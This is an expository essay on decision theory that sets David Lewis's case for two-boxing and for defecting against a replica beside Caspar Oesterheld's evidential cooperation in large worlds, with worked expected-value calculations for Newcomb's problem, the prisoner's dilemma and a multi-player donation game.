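# David Lewis's two-boxing and evidential cooperation in large worlds

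## Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and two rules of choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. Usually, an act that is a sign of a good outcome also helps to cause it. For example, studying for an exam helps a student pass, so learning that she will study is good news about her result. A long-running dispute in decision theory concerns acts that are signs of a good outcome but do nothing to cause it.

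Suppose that someone copies you atom for atom and puts the copy in a distant room exactly like yours. Each of you can either have a million dollars sent to the other or keep a thousand dollars for yourself. You each care only about your own bank balance, and nothing you do has any causal effect on the copy. If you cooperate by sending the million, the copy almost certainly does the same, and you end up a millionaire. If you keep the thousand, the copy almost certainly keeps its thousand too. But whether or not the copy sends you a million, you are a thousand dollars richer if you keep the thousand. Carlsmith's *Can you control the past* has a version with two deterministic AI systems that receive identical inputs, so they cannot choose differently.

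The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), held that you should keep the thousand, however alike the two of you are. Lewis defended causal decision theory, the view that an act should be judged by what it can be expected to cause. Caspar Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), held that you should cooperate. He applied the same reasoning to inhabitants of distant parts of the universe whom we can never affect, arguing that if we help what they value, that is evidence that they help what we value. The proposal is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a name that replaced "multiverse-wide superrationality", according to an *Overview* by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group. Lewis died in 2001, so any exchange between the two is a reconstruction from their texts.

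### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem in 1960, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she forecast that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she forecast that you would take both or choose at random. You know all this, and the contents will not change now.

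| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People disagree about the answer, and many on each side find it obvious. After *Scientific American* ran the problem in 1973, readers sent in hundreds of letters, which Nozick reported on the next year in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Most of the others thought the conditions impossible, and five recommended cheating. Professional philosophers lean toward taking both boxes. In a 2020 survey cited in an encyclopedia article on *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one. An earlier survey, which Oesterheld cites even though it counts against his own side, found specialists in decision theory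 especially likely to take both.

### Dominance, and when to trust it

The simplest argument for two-boxing is that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each column of the table. If the million is there, you get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, you get $1,000 instead of nothing. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds a friend who helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is full or empty, so you know her advice before she gives it.

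An act dominates its rival if it does better in every possible state of the world. Schwarz's example of a lazy student shows why dominance is a sound guide only with some restriction on the states. She reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in either case she has more fun if she does not study. Let passing without fun be worth 1 to her, passing with fun 5, failing without fun −8 and failing with fun −2. Not studying is better in both cases. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she does not. The expected value of studying is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. She was wrong to treat whether she passes as settled, because it depends on whether she studies.

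So the states must be independent of the act, but there are two kinds of independence they may need to have. They are *probabilistically* independent if the agent's probability for each state is the same whichever act she supposes she performs. They are *causally* independent if the act has no influence on which state obtains. The student's states fail both tests, so her case can't be used to choose between them. Newcomb's problem can, because your choice has no influence on the contents of the opaque box but is excellent evidence about them.

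A different table for the same problem brings this out. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, divide the possibilities by whether the predictor is right or wrong:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates in the second table. If the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, the new states are probabilistically independent of what you do, and if the predictor is also reliable, the left-hand column gets nearly all the probability. But the states depend causally on what you do, because the forecast already exists and your choice makes it right or wrong. Schmidtz and Wright conclude that using the second table is a mistake when you know that your choice doesn't affect what is in the box. Someone who cares only about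 probabilistic independence will conclude that using the first table is a mistake.

### Two ways of computing expected value

An act's expected value is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability. The two theories differ in which probability they use.

*Evidential* expected value weights each outcome by the probability of the state *given that the agent performs the act*. Where S₁ and S₂ are the possible states and v is the value of an outcome,

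V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × v(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × v(A and S₂).

*Causal* expected value, in its simplest form, takes states that the act cannot affect and weights them by their plain probabilities, the same for every act:

U(A) = P(S₁) × v(A and S₁) + P(S₂) × v(A and S₂).

In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished two quantities, which they called V and U. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, V measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and U measures how effective the act is in reaching the agent's goals. Evidential decision theorists think an act should be judged by how good the outcome is expected to be, given that one does it, so they maximize V, while causal decision theorists maximize U.

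Take a predictor who is 99% reliable, the figure in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019), and let value be proportional to money. The evidential calculation is:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

"99% reliable" here must mean that, given either choice, the agent is 99% confident that the predictor foresaw that choice. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with observing that this differs from being 99% confident of the choice given the forecast, and that neither figure follows from the other.

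One-boxing has a much higher evidential value than two-boxing, and its value would still be higher with a far less reliable predictor. Many of Gardner's readers worked out that the predictor's reliability only has to exceed 0.5005.

For the causal calculation, let *p* be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box:

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000.
- Two boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

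For any fixed probability *p* that the million is there, the expected payoff is exactly $1,000 higher for two-boxing than for one-boxing. If *p* is 1/2, two-boxing has an expected payoff of $501,000 and one-boxing $500,000.

The two-boxer expects the predictor to have foreseen her choice. An agent who is sure that she will take both boxes puts *p* at 0.01, so for her the causal value of two-boxing is $11,000, the same as its evidential value. Nozick told readers who accused two-boxers of wishful thinking that two-boxers do believe they will leave with only $1,000. The two rules differ over the value of one-boxing, the act she rejects. By the evidential rule, it would have been worth $990,000 to her. By the causal rule, it would have been worth $10,000, because the opaque box is almost certainly empty and leaving the thousand behind would not have filled it.

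### The prisoner's dilemma and its twin version

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is. In the usual story, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells and invite each to confess (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). Schwarz gives the prison sentences as follows, for a prisoner who cares only about her own.

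| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| You confess (defect) | 5 years | 0 years |
| You stay silent (cooperate) | 8 years | 1 year |

Confessing dominates, and both prisoners can see this, so they both confess and serve five years each when they could have served one. The game is one-shot. In a repeated game, your partner may respond in later rounds to what you do now, so cooperating can benefit you for ordinary causal reasons that nobody disputes.

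Suppose that your partner thinks much as you do, and that you are 80% confident that she will choose whatever you choose. Counting each year as −1, the evidential value of confessing is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, and that of silence is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4, so an evidential decision theorist stays silent. A causal decision theorist confesses despite the resemblance. If *q* is her probability that her partner confesses, confessing saves her an expected 1 + 2*q* years, which is between one and three.

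Nozick's 1969 essay also contains the extreme case, a prisoner's dilemma between twins so alike that each can be practically certain of choosing as the other does. The only outcomes left to consider seriously are that both stay silent and serve one year, or both confess and serve five. Confessing here seems perverse to many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that cooperating with a psychological twin is "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it would be a very good sign but would do nothing to keep the other player quiet. The copy in the distant room is a twin of this kind, with money in place of prison years. Lewis went further and argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem.

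### What it means for two decisions to be correlated

Both the one-boxer and the prisoner who stays silent rely on a correlation between their own choice and someone else's. In everyday statistics, a correlation is a pattern in many observations, such as the tendency of taller people to weigh more. A single decision has no such pattern behind it, so the word needs another sense. Richard Jeffrey, in *Decision*, defines it by the agent's own probabilities. Two events are positively correlated for you if your probability that both happen is greater than the product of your probabilities for each. Suppose you give yourself a 0.5 probability of cooperating, give your copy the same, and put the probability that you both cooperate at 0.45, which is greater than the product, 0.25. Then the probability that your copy cooperates is 0.9 given that you cooperate and 0.1 given that you defect.

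Oesterheld points out that observed frequencies can fail to show a correlation of this kind. If two copies play a hundred times and both cooperate every time, their choices never vary, so the record shows no statistical correlation between them. An agent who does not yet know what she will do can still be certain that her copy will do the same.

One choice can be evidence about another without influencing it. The Stanford entry on causal decision theory gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Suppose it lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and you think the two equally likely. Your probability of heads on the second toss is 0.5, but it should rise to 0.82 after you see heads on the first. The first toss doesn't affect the second, but both depend on the bias. Similarly, the choices of two copies both depend on the make-up they shared when they were copied, and a predictor who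 has studied your brain bases her forecast on the same facts that lead to your choice.

Correlations with a common cause also made Nozick distrust evidential reasoning. He imagined a man who knows that his father was either S, who died young of an inherited disease, or T, who did not carry it. The gene for the disease also brings a tendency towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing an academic career would be evidence that S was his father. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore take up baseball. The man's choice changes his estimate of who his father was, but it cannot change who his father was. Nozick added that a parallel with a clear case does not by itself settle a hard one, since whatever makes the hard case hard might also be a reason to decide it differently.

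Defenders of evidential decision theory have a reply to examples like this one, which the coin illustrates. Once you know the coin's bias, you learn nothing more about the second toss from the first. Similarly, if the gene works by giving people a taste for scholarship, a man who feels the taste already has evidence that he carries the gene, and he gets no further evidence by acting on it. Ellery Eells extended this reply to Newcomb's problem. He argued that an agent who reflects on her own beliefs and desires will learn nothing further about the forecast from her choice, so even an evidential decision theorist should take both boxes. The reply is harder to apply to an exact copy, because you may know everything you want and believe and still not know what you will choose. Until you know that, your choice is evidence about the copy's.

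## Lewis's case for taking both boxes and for defecting against a replica

Lewis argued in 1979 that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same problem. If he is right, anyone who takes both boxes should also defect against a like-minded partner, and anyone who cooperates with such a partner should take one box.

### From the predictor to the other prisoner

Lewis starts with a prisoner's dilemma that uses the prizes from Newcomb's problem. Two prisoners sit in separate rooms, each facing a transparent box containing $1,000. A prisoner defects by taking the thousand, which Lewis calls "ratting" because he considers it rational. A prisoner who leaves the thousand gets nothing for it, but her partner receives an opaque box containing $1,000,000.

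| | Partner leaves her thousand | Partner takes her thousand |
|---|---|---|
| You leave your thousand | $1,000,000 each | You $0, partner $1,001,000 |
| You take your thousand | You $1,001,000, partner $0 | $1,000 each |

This is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Lewis sums up each prisoner's situation in three conditions:

1. You can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. You may also receive a million, but nothing you do now has any effect on whether you receive it.
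3. You will receive the million if and only if your partner does not take her thousand.

Newcomb's problem also meets the first two conditions, since taking only the opaque box means leaving the thousand. Its third condition is instead that you get the million if and only if someone has predicted that you will leave your thousand. Lewis turns this into the third condition of the Prisoner's Dilemma by a series of substitutions.

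Lewis first removes the predictor. Making the forecast in advance is one good way to ensure that you cannot affect it, but a forecast made during or after your choice would do as well if you had no influence on it. Nobody has to make a forecast at all. A computer could run some process and, depending on the outcome, send a pulse of current to a machine that puts the million in the box. The outcome only has to be one that *could* justify a prediction that you will leave the thousand.

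Lewis thinks the best process of this kind is simulation, which means making a replica of you, putting it in a replica of your predicament, and seeing whether it takes its thousand. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus. You now get the million if and only if your replica leaves its thousand. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as your fellow prisoner. Once she takes the replica's place, this condition becomes the prisoner's third condition. Lewis concludes that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

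### How much alike the prisoners must be

A fellow prisoner is usually a much worse guide to your choice than Newcomb's predictor. Lewis's answer is that even a very poor guide is good enough to set the two decision theories against each other. Let *p* be your probability that your partner leaves her thousand given that you leave yours, and let *q* be your probability that she leaves hers given that you take yours. The evidential values are:

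- Leave the thousand: *p* × $1,000,000.
- Take the thousand: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Leaving the $1,000 has the higher value when (*p* − *q*) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. In general, *p* − *q* must exceed *r*, the ratio of the value of the thousand to the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, *r* is 0.001.

Lewis puts the result in terms of reliability. Your partner's choice "predicts" yours correctly when she does what you do. The probability of this is *p* if you leave your thousand and 1 − *q* if you take it, so the average of the two is

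(*p* + 1 − *q*) / 2 = 1/2 + (*p* − *q*) / 2.

This average exceeds (1 + *r*) / 2 exactly when *p* − *q* exceeds *r*. When *r* is 0.001, the threshold is 0.5005, the figure Gardner's readers had found for Newcomb's predictor.

Suppose that *p* is 0.51 and *q* is 0.49, so that your partner's choice predicts yours barely better than a coin toss would. Leaving the thousand then has an evidential value of $510,000, and taking it has one of $490,000 + $1,000 = $491,000, so an evidential decision theorist leaves the thousand.

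The two reliabilities don't have to be equal. If your partner nearly always leaves her thousand, *p* might be 0.95 and *q* 0.90. She then predicts defection very poorly, matching you only 10% of the time when you defect. But the average reliability is 0.525, and leaving the thousand still has the higher evidential value, $950,000 against $901,000.

In a footnote, Lewis considers cases that fall below the threshold because the partners are too unlike each other, both are apt to choose at random, or the thousand is worth too much compared with the million. Evidential and causal decision theorists agree that you should defect in these cases, but Lewis would still allow people to call them versions of Newcomb's problem.

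Even above the threshold, Lewis thinks it rational to defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", because your partner would have done the same thing whichever choice you had made. As in Newcomb's problem, the causal value of taking the thousand is therefore $1,000 higher than that of leaving it. If you were certain that your partner would match you, the evidential value of leaving the thousand would be $1,000,000 and that of taking it only $1,000, but the causal advantage of taking it would still be $1,000.

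### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis set out the general rule behind this verdict in his 1981 paper "Causal Decision Theory", reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*. The rule uses what he calls *dependency hypotheses*, which are maximally specific propositions about how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now.

Lewis's example is a cat named Bruce, whom he can brush, stroke or leave alone. Bruce may purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. A dependency hypothesis specifies what Bruce would do in response to each of the three acts, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such hypotheses. On some of them Lewis fully controls the purring, and on another Bruce doesn't purr whatever Lewis does.

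You may be unsure which dependency hypothesis is true, but you have no influence over which one is. Lewis's rule, as Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, writes it, is to choose the act with the highest value of

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K),

where the sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K. P(K) is your unconditional probability for a hypothesis, and V(A and K) is the value of doing A if that hypothesis is true. The rule does not make Lewis repeat the lazy student's mistake. One of her dependency hypotheses is that she would pass if she studied and fail if she didn't, so studying gets credit for the passes it would cause.

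For a choice with a replica, there are four hypotheses to consider:

| Dependency hypothesis | You leave the thousand | You take the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| The replica would leave its thousand whatever you did | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The replica would take its thousand whatever you did | $0 | $1,000 |
| The replica would do whatever you did | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The replica would do the opposite of what you did | $0 | $1,001,000 |

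You are sure that you have no influence on the replica, so you give zero probability to both hypotheses on which its act depends on yours. Under each remaining hypothesis, taking the thousand gets you $1,000 more, so it has the higher causal value whatever probabilities you give those hypotheses.

"The replica will do whatever I do" does not imply "the replica would do whatever I did". You can be certain that the replica's choice will match yours and still think that, if you had chosen differently, its choice would have stayed the same. Some people will object that if you had chosen differently, you must have had a different make-up, and so the replica would have had a different make-up too. Lewis calls this reasoning "back-tracking", because it goes from a different act back to a different cause and then forward to a different effect. He excludes it from dependency hypotheses. In his example,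 he is sure that stroking Bruce has no influence on the purring, but he would stroke Bruce only in a mood that makes Bruce purr by telepathy. In a back-tracking sense, Bruce would purr if Lewis stroked him, but the stroking would not cause the purring.

Lewis's verdict depends on your being almost sure that you have no influence over the replica. Suppose you gave probability *s* to the hypothesis that the replica would do whatever you did, and no probability to the hypothesis that it would do the opposite. The causal value of leaving the thousand would then exceed that of taking it by *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. If *s* were more than one in a thousand, even a causal decision theorist would leave the thousand, whereas a perfect correlation without influence would give her no reason to.

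Lewis's theory also doesn't fully cover exact copies. His 1981 paper leaves out agents who are unsure who or where they are, including those who think they may have close duplicates. He had discussed such agents elsewhere without considering causal decision theory, and he wrote that he trusted no further problems would come from combining the two topics. Unlike an ordinary fellow prisoner, an atom-for-atom copy can make you such an agent, because you may be unable to tell which of the two you are.

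### Managing the news

The 1981 paper also contains Lewis's best-known objection to evidential decision theory. In his example, you can take or leave a small good, and you may also suffer a great evil, which nothing you do now can affect. But you think that some earlier state of affairs, also beyond your control, would make you more likely both to take the good and to suffer the evil. Taking the good is therefore evidence that you will suffer the evil.

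Let *g* be the value of the good and *e* the disvalue of the evil. An evidential decision theorist declines the good if taking it raises her probability of the evil by more than *g*/*e*. The same condition applies in the prisoner's dilemma, where the good is the thousand and the evil is the loss of the million. Lewis thinks declining is useless. If the earlier state obtains, acting as if it did not won't change it, and all you gain is not hearing the bad news. He compares the person who declines to an ostrich and calls her policy "managing the news". He stipulates that the dismay of hearing the news is not a significant harm in its own right, so avoiding it cannot justify giving up the good.

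Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, shows where this disagreement enters the formulas. The evidential value of an act can also be written as a sum over dependency hypotheses:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(A and K).

This rule differs from Lewis's only in using P(K | A) in place of P(K). V(A and K) accounts for what the act would bring about, and P(K | A) adds the evidence the act would give about circumstances it cannot change.

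Under Lewis's rule, an act's value can still depend on how likely you think you are to do it. In Gallow's version of Newcomb's problem, a game show guarantees $10,000 behind the first door and puts $1,000,000 behind the second if its software, which is 51% reliable, predicts that you will open only the second. If *b* is your probability that you will open both, the causal value of opening only the second door is $510,000 − $20,000*b*, and that of opening both is $520,000 − $20,000*b*. The more confident you are that you will open both doors, the less money you expect behind them, but opening both is worth $10,000 more whatever the value of *b*.

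Richard Jeffrey, who developed the evidential theory that Lewis criticized, thought there was no real difference between preferring an act and preferring the news of it, because the agent makes the news. Someone who agrees with Jeffrey will not accept that the ostrich's policy is useless, since people who decline the good suffer the evil less often. So Lewis's description of the policy shows why it seems strange to a causal decision theorist, but does not give a committed evidential decision theorist an independent reason to change her mind.

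Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that evidential decision theory mismanages the news, but deny that Newcomb's problem shows it. They point out that rival theories, such as functional decision theory, give the same verdict as evidential decision theory, and that whatever is wrong with those rivals does not come from ostrich-like advice. They offer a different case against evidential decision theory. Gallow accepts Lewis's verdict on Newcomb's problem but thinks causal decision theory wrongly ignores the evidence your choice can give about how much good it would do. Counting that evidence would not support cooperating in Lewis's dilemma, because taking the thousand improves your position by exactly $1,000 whatever your partner does.

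Lewis also answered Eells's argument that a reflective agent learns nothing new from her own choice. He granted that Newcomb problems do not arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes complete self-knowledge. But he thought that decision theory should also cover what is rational for people who don't fully know their own beliefs and desires, and who can therefore still learn something from their choices.

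### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers argue that two-boxing can't be rational, because one-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose. He says the predictor had reserved the riches for people who would choose irrationally. Lewis writes that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality because "rewards" would suggest that the irrational choice caused the payment.

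Lewis wanted to know whether one-boxers had to accept this reply. Perhaps everyone could agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined that the predictor changes sides. The predictor used to leave the million for people who chose irrationally by the causal standard. He now announces, convincingly, that he will leave it only for those he expects to choose irrationally by the *evidential* standard. Lewis shows that this story contradicts itself whichever choice is supposed to be irrational:

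- Suppose one-boxing is evidentially irrational. The predictor then leaves the million for one-boxers, so one-boxing is excellent evidence of a million and is evidentially rational after all.
- Suppose two-boxing is evidentially irrational. The predictor then leaves the million for two-boxers, so two-boxing is evidentially rational.
- Suppose the two choices are tied, so that neither is irrational. The predictor then never leaves the million. Two-boxing is better by $1,000, so there is no tie.

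In discussion, someone suggested to Lewis that the story was possible after all. A subject might be certain that she will do the evidentially rational thing, conclude that there is no million for her, and take both boxes. Her probability of a million given that she takes one box would then be undefined, since she assigns zero probability to taking one box. Lewis replied that someone certain of what she will do is no longer deliberating.

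An evidential decision theorist therefore can't expect, when she chooses, that the irrational act will be the one that comes with riches. If she expects an act to come with riches large enough to outweigh everything else, that expectation makes the act rational by her standard. A causal decision theorist can expect the irrational act to come with riches, and in Newcomb's problem she does. Lewis regretfully called the dispute "a standoff", because each side can consistently keep its own view of what the one-boxers' wealth proves.

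*Richness and rationality* (2018) later argues for the same conclusion, that the retort does not settle whether causal decision theory is adequate. Isaacs and Levinstein are less neutral, arguing in a preprint of *EDT and the Ostrich* that their new case exposes a flaw in the retort itself.

The same exchange arises for prisoners. Two like-minded cooperators get a million dollars each, and two like-minded defectors get a thousand each. Lewis's paper is about the predictor, but his reply also applies to prisoners if the two problems are the same. On that reply, a defector whose partner also defects could not have got the million whatever she chose.

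### Whether the two problems are one

Some philosophers doubt Lewis's claim that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. Jordan Howard Sobel accepted in 1985 that many cases fit the structure of both, but questioned whether the claim holds in general. José Luis Bermúdez raised a deeper objection in 2013. Newcomb's problem depends on your confidence that the predictor has foreseen your choice. If you are equally confident that your partner in a prisoner's dilemma will match your choice, you have in effect ruled out the outcomes in which only one of you cooperates. Bermúdez thinks that without those outcomes you no longer face a prisoner's dilemma.

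Lewis's threshold weakens this objection. When *p* is 0.51 and *q* is 0.49, you give a 49% probability to a mismatch whatever you choose, so all four outcomes are realistic possibilities and the two decision theories still disagree. Bermúdez's objection is stronger against near-perfect replicas, where a mismatch is almost impossible.

One critic replied that Bermúdez was assuming that the prisoner's dilemma is harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem. Bermúdez answered in 2015 that the two involve different kinds of choice. A prisoner makes a *strategic* choice, because her partner is also working out what to do, whereas someone facing Newcomb's problem makes a *parametric* choice and can treat the boxes' contents as a fixed part of her surroundings. Lewis's defenders respond that this distinction cannot separate the two problems, and that two Newcomb problems side by side have enough features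 of a game to count as a game.

If Lewis is wrong about this, a person could consistently take one box and still defect against a like-minded partner. Lewis would also lose one reply to people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too bizarre to teach us anything, namely that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". His argument for defecting would not be affected, because it relies only on the payoffs and the assumption that your choice has no effect on your partner's. The evidential argument for cooperating would not be affected either, since *p* and *q* are probabilities about the partner herself and do not depend on any comparison with a predictor.

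## Oesterheld's case for cooperating with distant agents

Lewis thought that two prisoners should both defect, however alike they are. Hofstadter (1985), a cognitive scientist, thought the opposite. In 1983 he ran an experiment for his column in *Scientific American*, in which 20 friends and colleagues each had to choose once, without conferring, whether to cooperate or defect. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. One participant, Martin Gardner, whose own column had discussed Newcomb's problem a decade earlier, said that the dilemma was "like Newcomb's paradox" and defected.

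Hofstadter thought that the defectors had reasoned badly. Schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 all get 39, because they work out the answer rather than choose it. If the dilemma also has an answer that reasoning can find, then everyone who reasons well will reach it. They will either all cooperate or all defect, and they all do better if they all cooperate. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason *superrationality*.

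A causal decision theorist can accept nearly all of this. She agrees that rational players will give the same answer, but thinks that answer is to defect. The logician Raymond Smullyan told Hofstadter that he would defect even against his own clone. Hofstadter was disturbed by how firmly his clear-headed friends held this view. He wondered whether his argument was like the sentence "This sentence is true", which one can consistently take to be either true or false.

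### The donation game

Oesterheld relies less on the players' shared rationality than on their thinking about such problems in similar ways. In his simplified version of the experiment, 20 players each receive a letter. Cooperating adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 players, and defecting adds $5 to the player's own payoff. Each player cares only about her own money.

| | All 19 others cooperate | All 19 others defect |
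|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $38 | $0 |
| You defect | $43 | $5 |

Defecting pays $5 more however many of the others cooperate, so a causal decision theorist defects. For the evidential calculation, let *p* be your probability that any given player cooperates if you do, and *q* your probability that she cooperates if you defect. The evidential values are:

- Cooperate: 19 × $2 × *p* = $38*p*.
- Defect: $5 + $38*q*.

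Cooperating has the higher value when *p* − *q* exceeds 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.4, cooperating is worth $22.80 and defecting $20.20. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, cooperating is worth $20.90 and defecting $22.10. The condition has the same form as Lewis's threshold for prisoners, except that it depends on the number of players. With 1,000 others instead of 19, any difference above a quarter of a percentage point would be enough.

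The correlation also depends on what you already know about the other players. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting the replies to such letters, and who tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. You can now learn almost nothing more about their choices from your own, so you no longer have an evidential reason to cooperate. He therefore thinks superrationality matters little in dealings between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices.

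### From 20 players to a multiverse

We have no such evidence about agents in places we can never observe, and there may be many of them. If space is infinite, it probably contains civilizations far beyond the region we can see. Oesterheld quotes the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called an infinite universe the simplest and most popular model. Other theories with the same consequence include a universe that expands and collapses in endless cycles, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. Even someone who thinks a large universe is only 50% likely has a reason to plan mainly for that case, because in a large universe her choice is evidence about far more agents. This reason does not apply to everyone, since a person who wants to raise average welfare would have more influence in a small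 universe.

Oesterheld argues that the inhabitants of a multiverse are in much the same position as players of the donation game. Some of them make correlated decisions, they have different goals, and none of them can influence the others' choices. They can also sometimes do a lot for another agent's goals while sacrificing little of their own, if the other agent cares about what happens in distant places.

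In Oesterheld's example, one agent wants only to reduce suffering and lives in a world where little is left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or create a happy society that makes art and does science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. A distant art lover lives in a world already full of interesting things, but it also contains wars, loneliness and suffering animals, and she could relieve much of this while giving up little of what she values. Both gain a lot if each helps the other's goal, and very little if each pursues her own. Neither will ever learn what the other did, but if they think alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps too.

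### How much weight to give other values

Oesterheld works out how far this reasoning goes in an idealized case. Suppose that *n* agents make perfectly correlated choices, and that helping one agent's values is on average neutral for the values of the rest. Each can produce *b*ᵤ units of value for herself, or *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ units for each of *k* agents picked at random from the *n*. If you choose to benefit yourself, so does everyone else, and you get *b*ᵤ. If you choose to help others, so does everyone else. Each of the *n* agents then has a *k*/*n* chance of helping you, so you can expect

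*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ = *k* × *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ.

You should therefore help others whenever *k* × *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ is greater than *b*ᵤ. If *k* is 1, your own values get no priority, so you should help a randomly chosen agent whenever you can do even slightly more for her values than for your own.

This result depends on perfect correlation, which Oesterheld calls unrealistic. He also considers two agents who can each help the other and have an 80% chance of making the same choice. Cooperating then raises the probability that the other cooperates from 0.2 to 0.8, so it has the higher expected value only if *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ is more than *b*ᵤ/0.6, or five-thirds of *b*ᵤ.

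### Weak correlations and near-copies

Most distant agents are much less like us than that, but Oesterheld argues that their number makes up for this. Suppose that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with you at all, but that a billion others do, and that each of these is one percentage point more likely to cooperate if you do. You can then expect 10 million more cooperators if you cooperate. If the billion agents decide mostly independently of one another, a large number of extra cooperators is close to certain, so Oesterheld denies that cooperating is a gamble on a tiny chance of a huge prize.

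Large numbers help only if agents whose values differ from yours respond to your choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million other agents share your values and a million hold a different set. Each agent can add 1 unit to their own values or cooperate by adding 3 units to the other set. If you cooperate, each of the two million becomes one percentage point more likely to cooperate. Your values gain 30,000 units from 10,000 extra cooperators in the other group. They lose 10,000 units from 10,000 extra cooperators in your own group, and 1 more from your own choice. Cooperating therefore leaves your values 19,999 units better off.

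If the agents who share your values respond by five points and the others still respond by one, the gain is still 30,000, but the loss rises to 50,001, so you should defect. Adding more agents to both groups would not change this. When the groups are large and equal in size, cooperation is worthwhile only if the agents who share your values respond less than about three times as strongly as the others, because each gift is worth three times what the giver gives up. If each gift were worth 100 times what the giver gives up, as in the example of the art lover, cooperation could be worthwhile even at a ratio of nearly 100.

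This is why it matters whether we correlate mainly with near-copies of ourselves. They probably share our values, so we have no need to trade with them. Oesterheld doubts that we correlate mainly with such agents. A decision theory is a way of pursuing goals, whatever they are, so even a pure sadist could use the same one as you. He notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who have both written on the subject, reject purely causal reasoning but have very different values. He concedes that values and ways of deciding may be related in practice, but thinks it very unlikely that the relation is strong enough to make much difference. His examples show that agents with different values can reason alike, but not that they correlate nearly as strongly as agents who share values, and the result in the illustration depends on how these correlations compare.

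Later critics have concentrated on this point. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Buhler argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process evidence in similar ways and have seen similar evidence. Agents who meet all these conditions probably have a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, which would tend to give them similar values too. Buhler asks whether a woman's decisions just after lunch are more likely to correlate with her own before lunch or with those of an unrelated agent elsewhere in the multiverse who accepts superrationality. He accepts that, in theory, people should cooperate with distant agents, but thinks they know too little about which agents' decisions correlate with theirs to change what they do.

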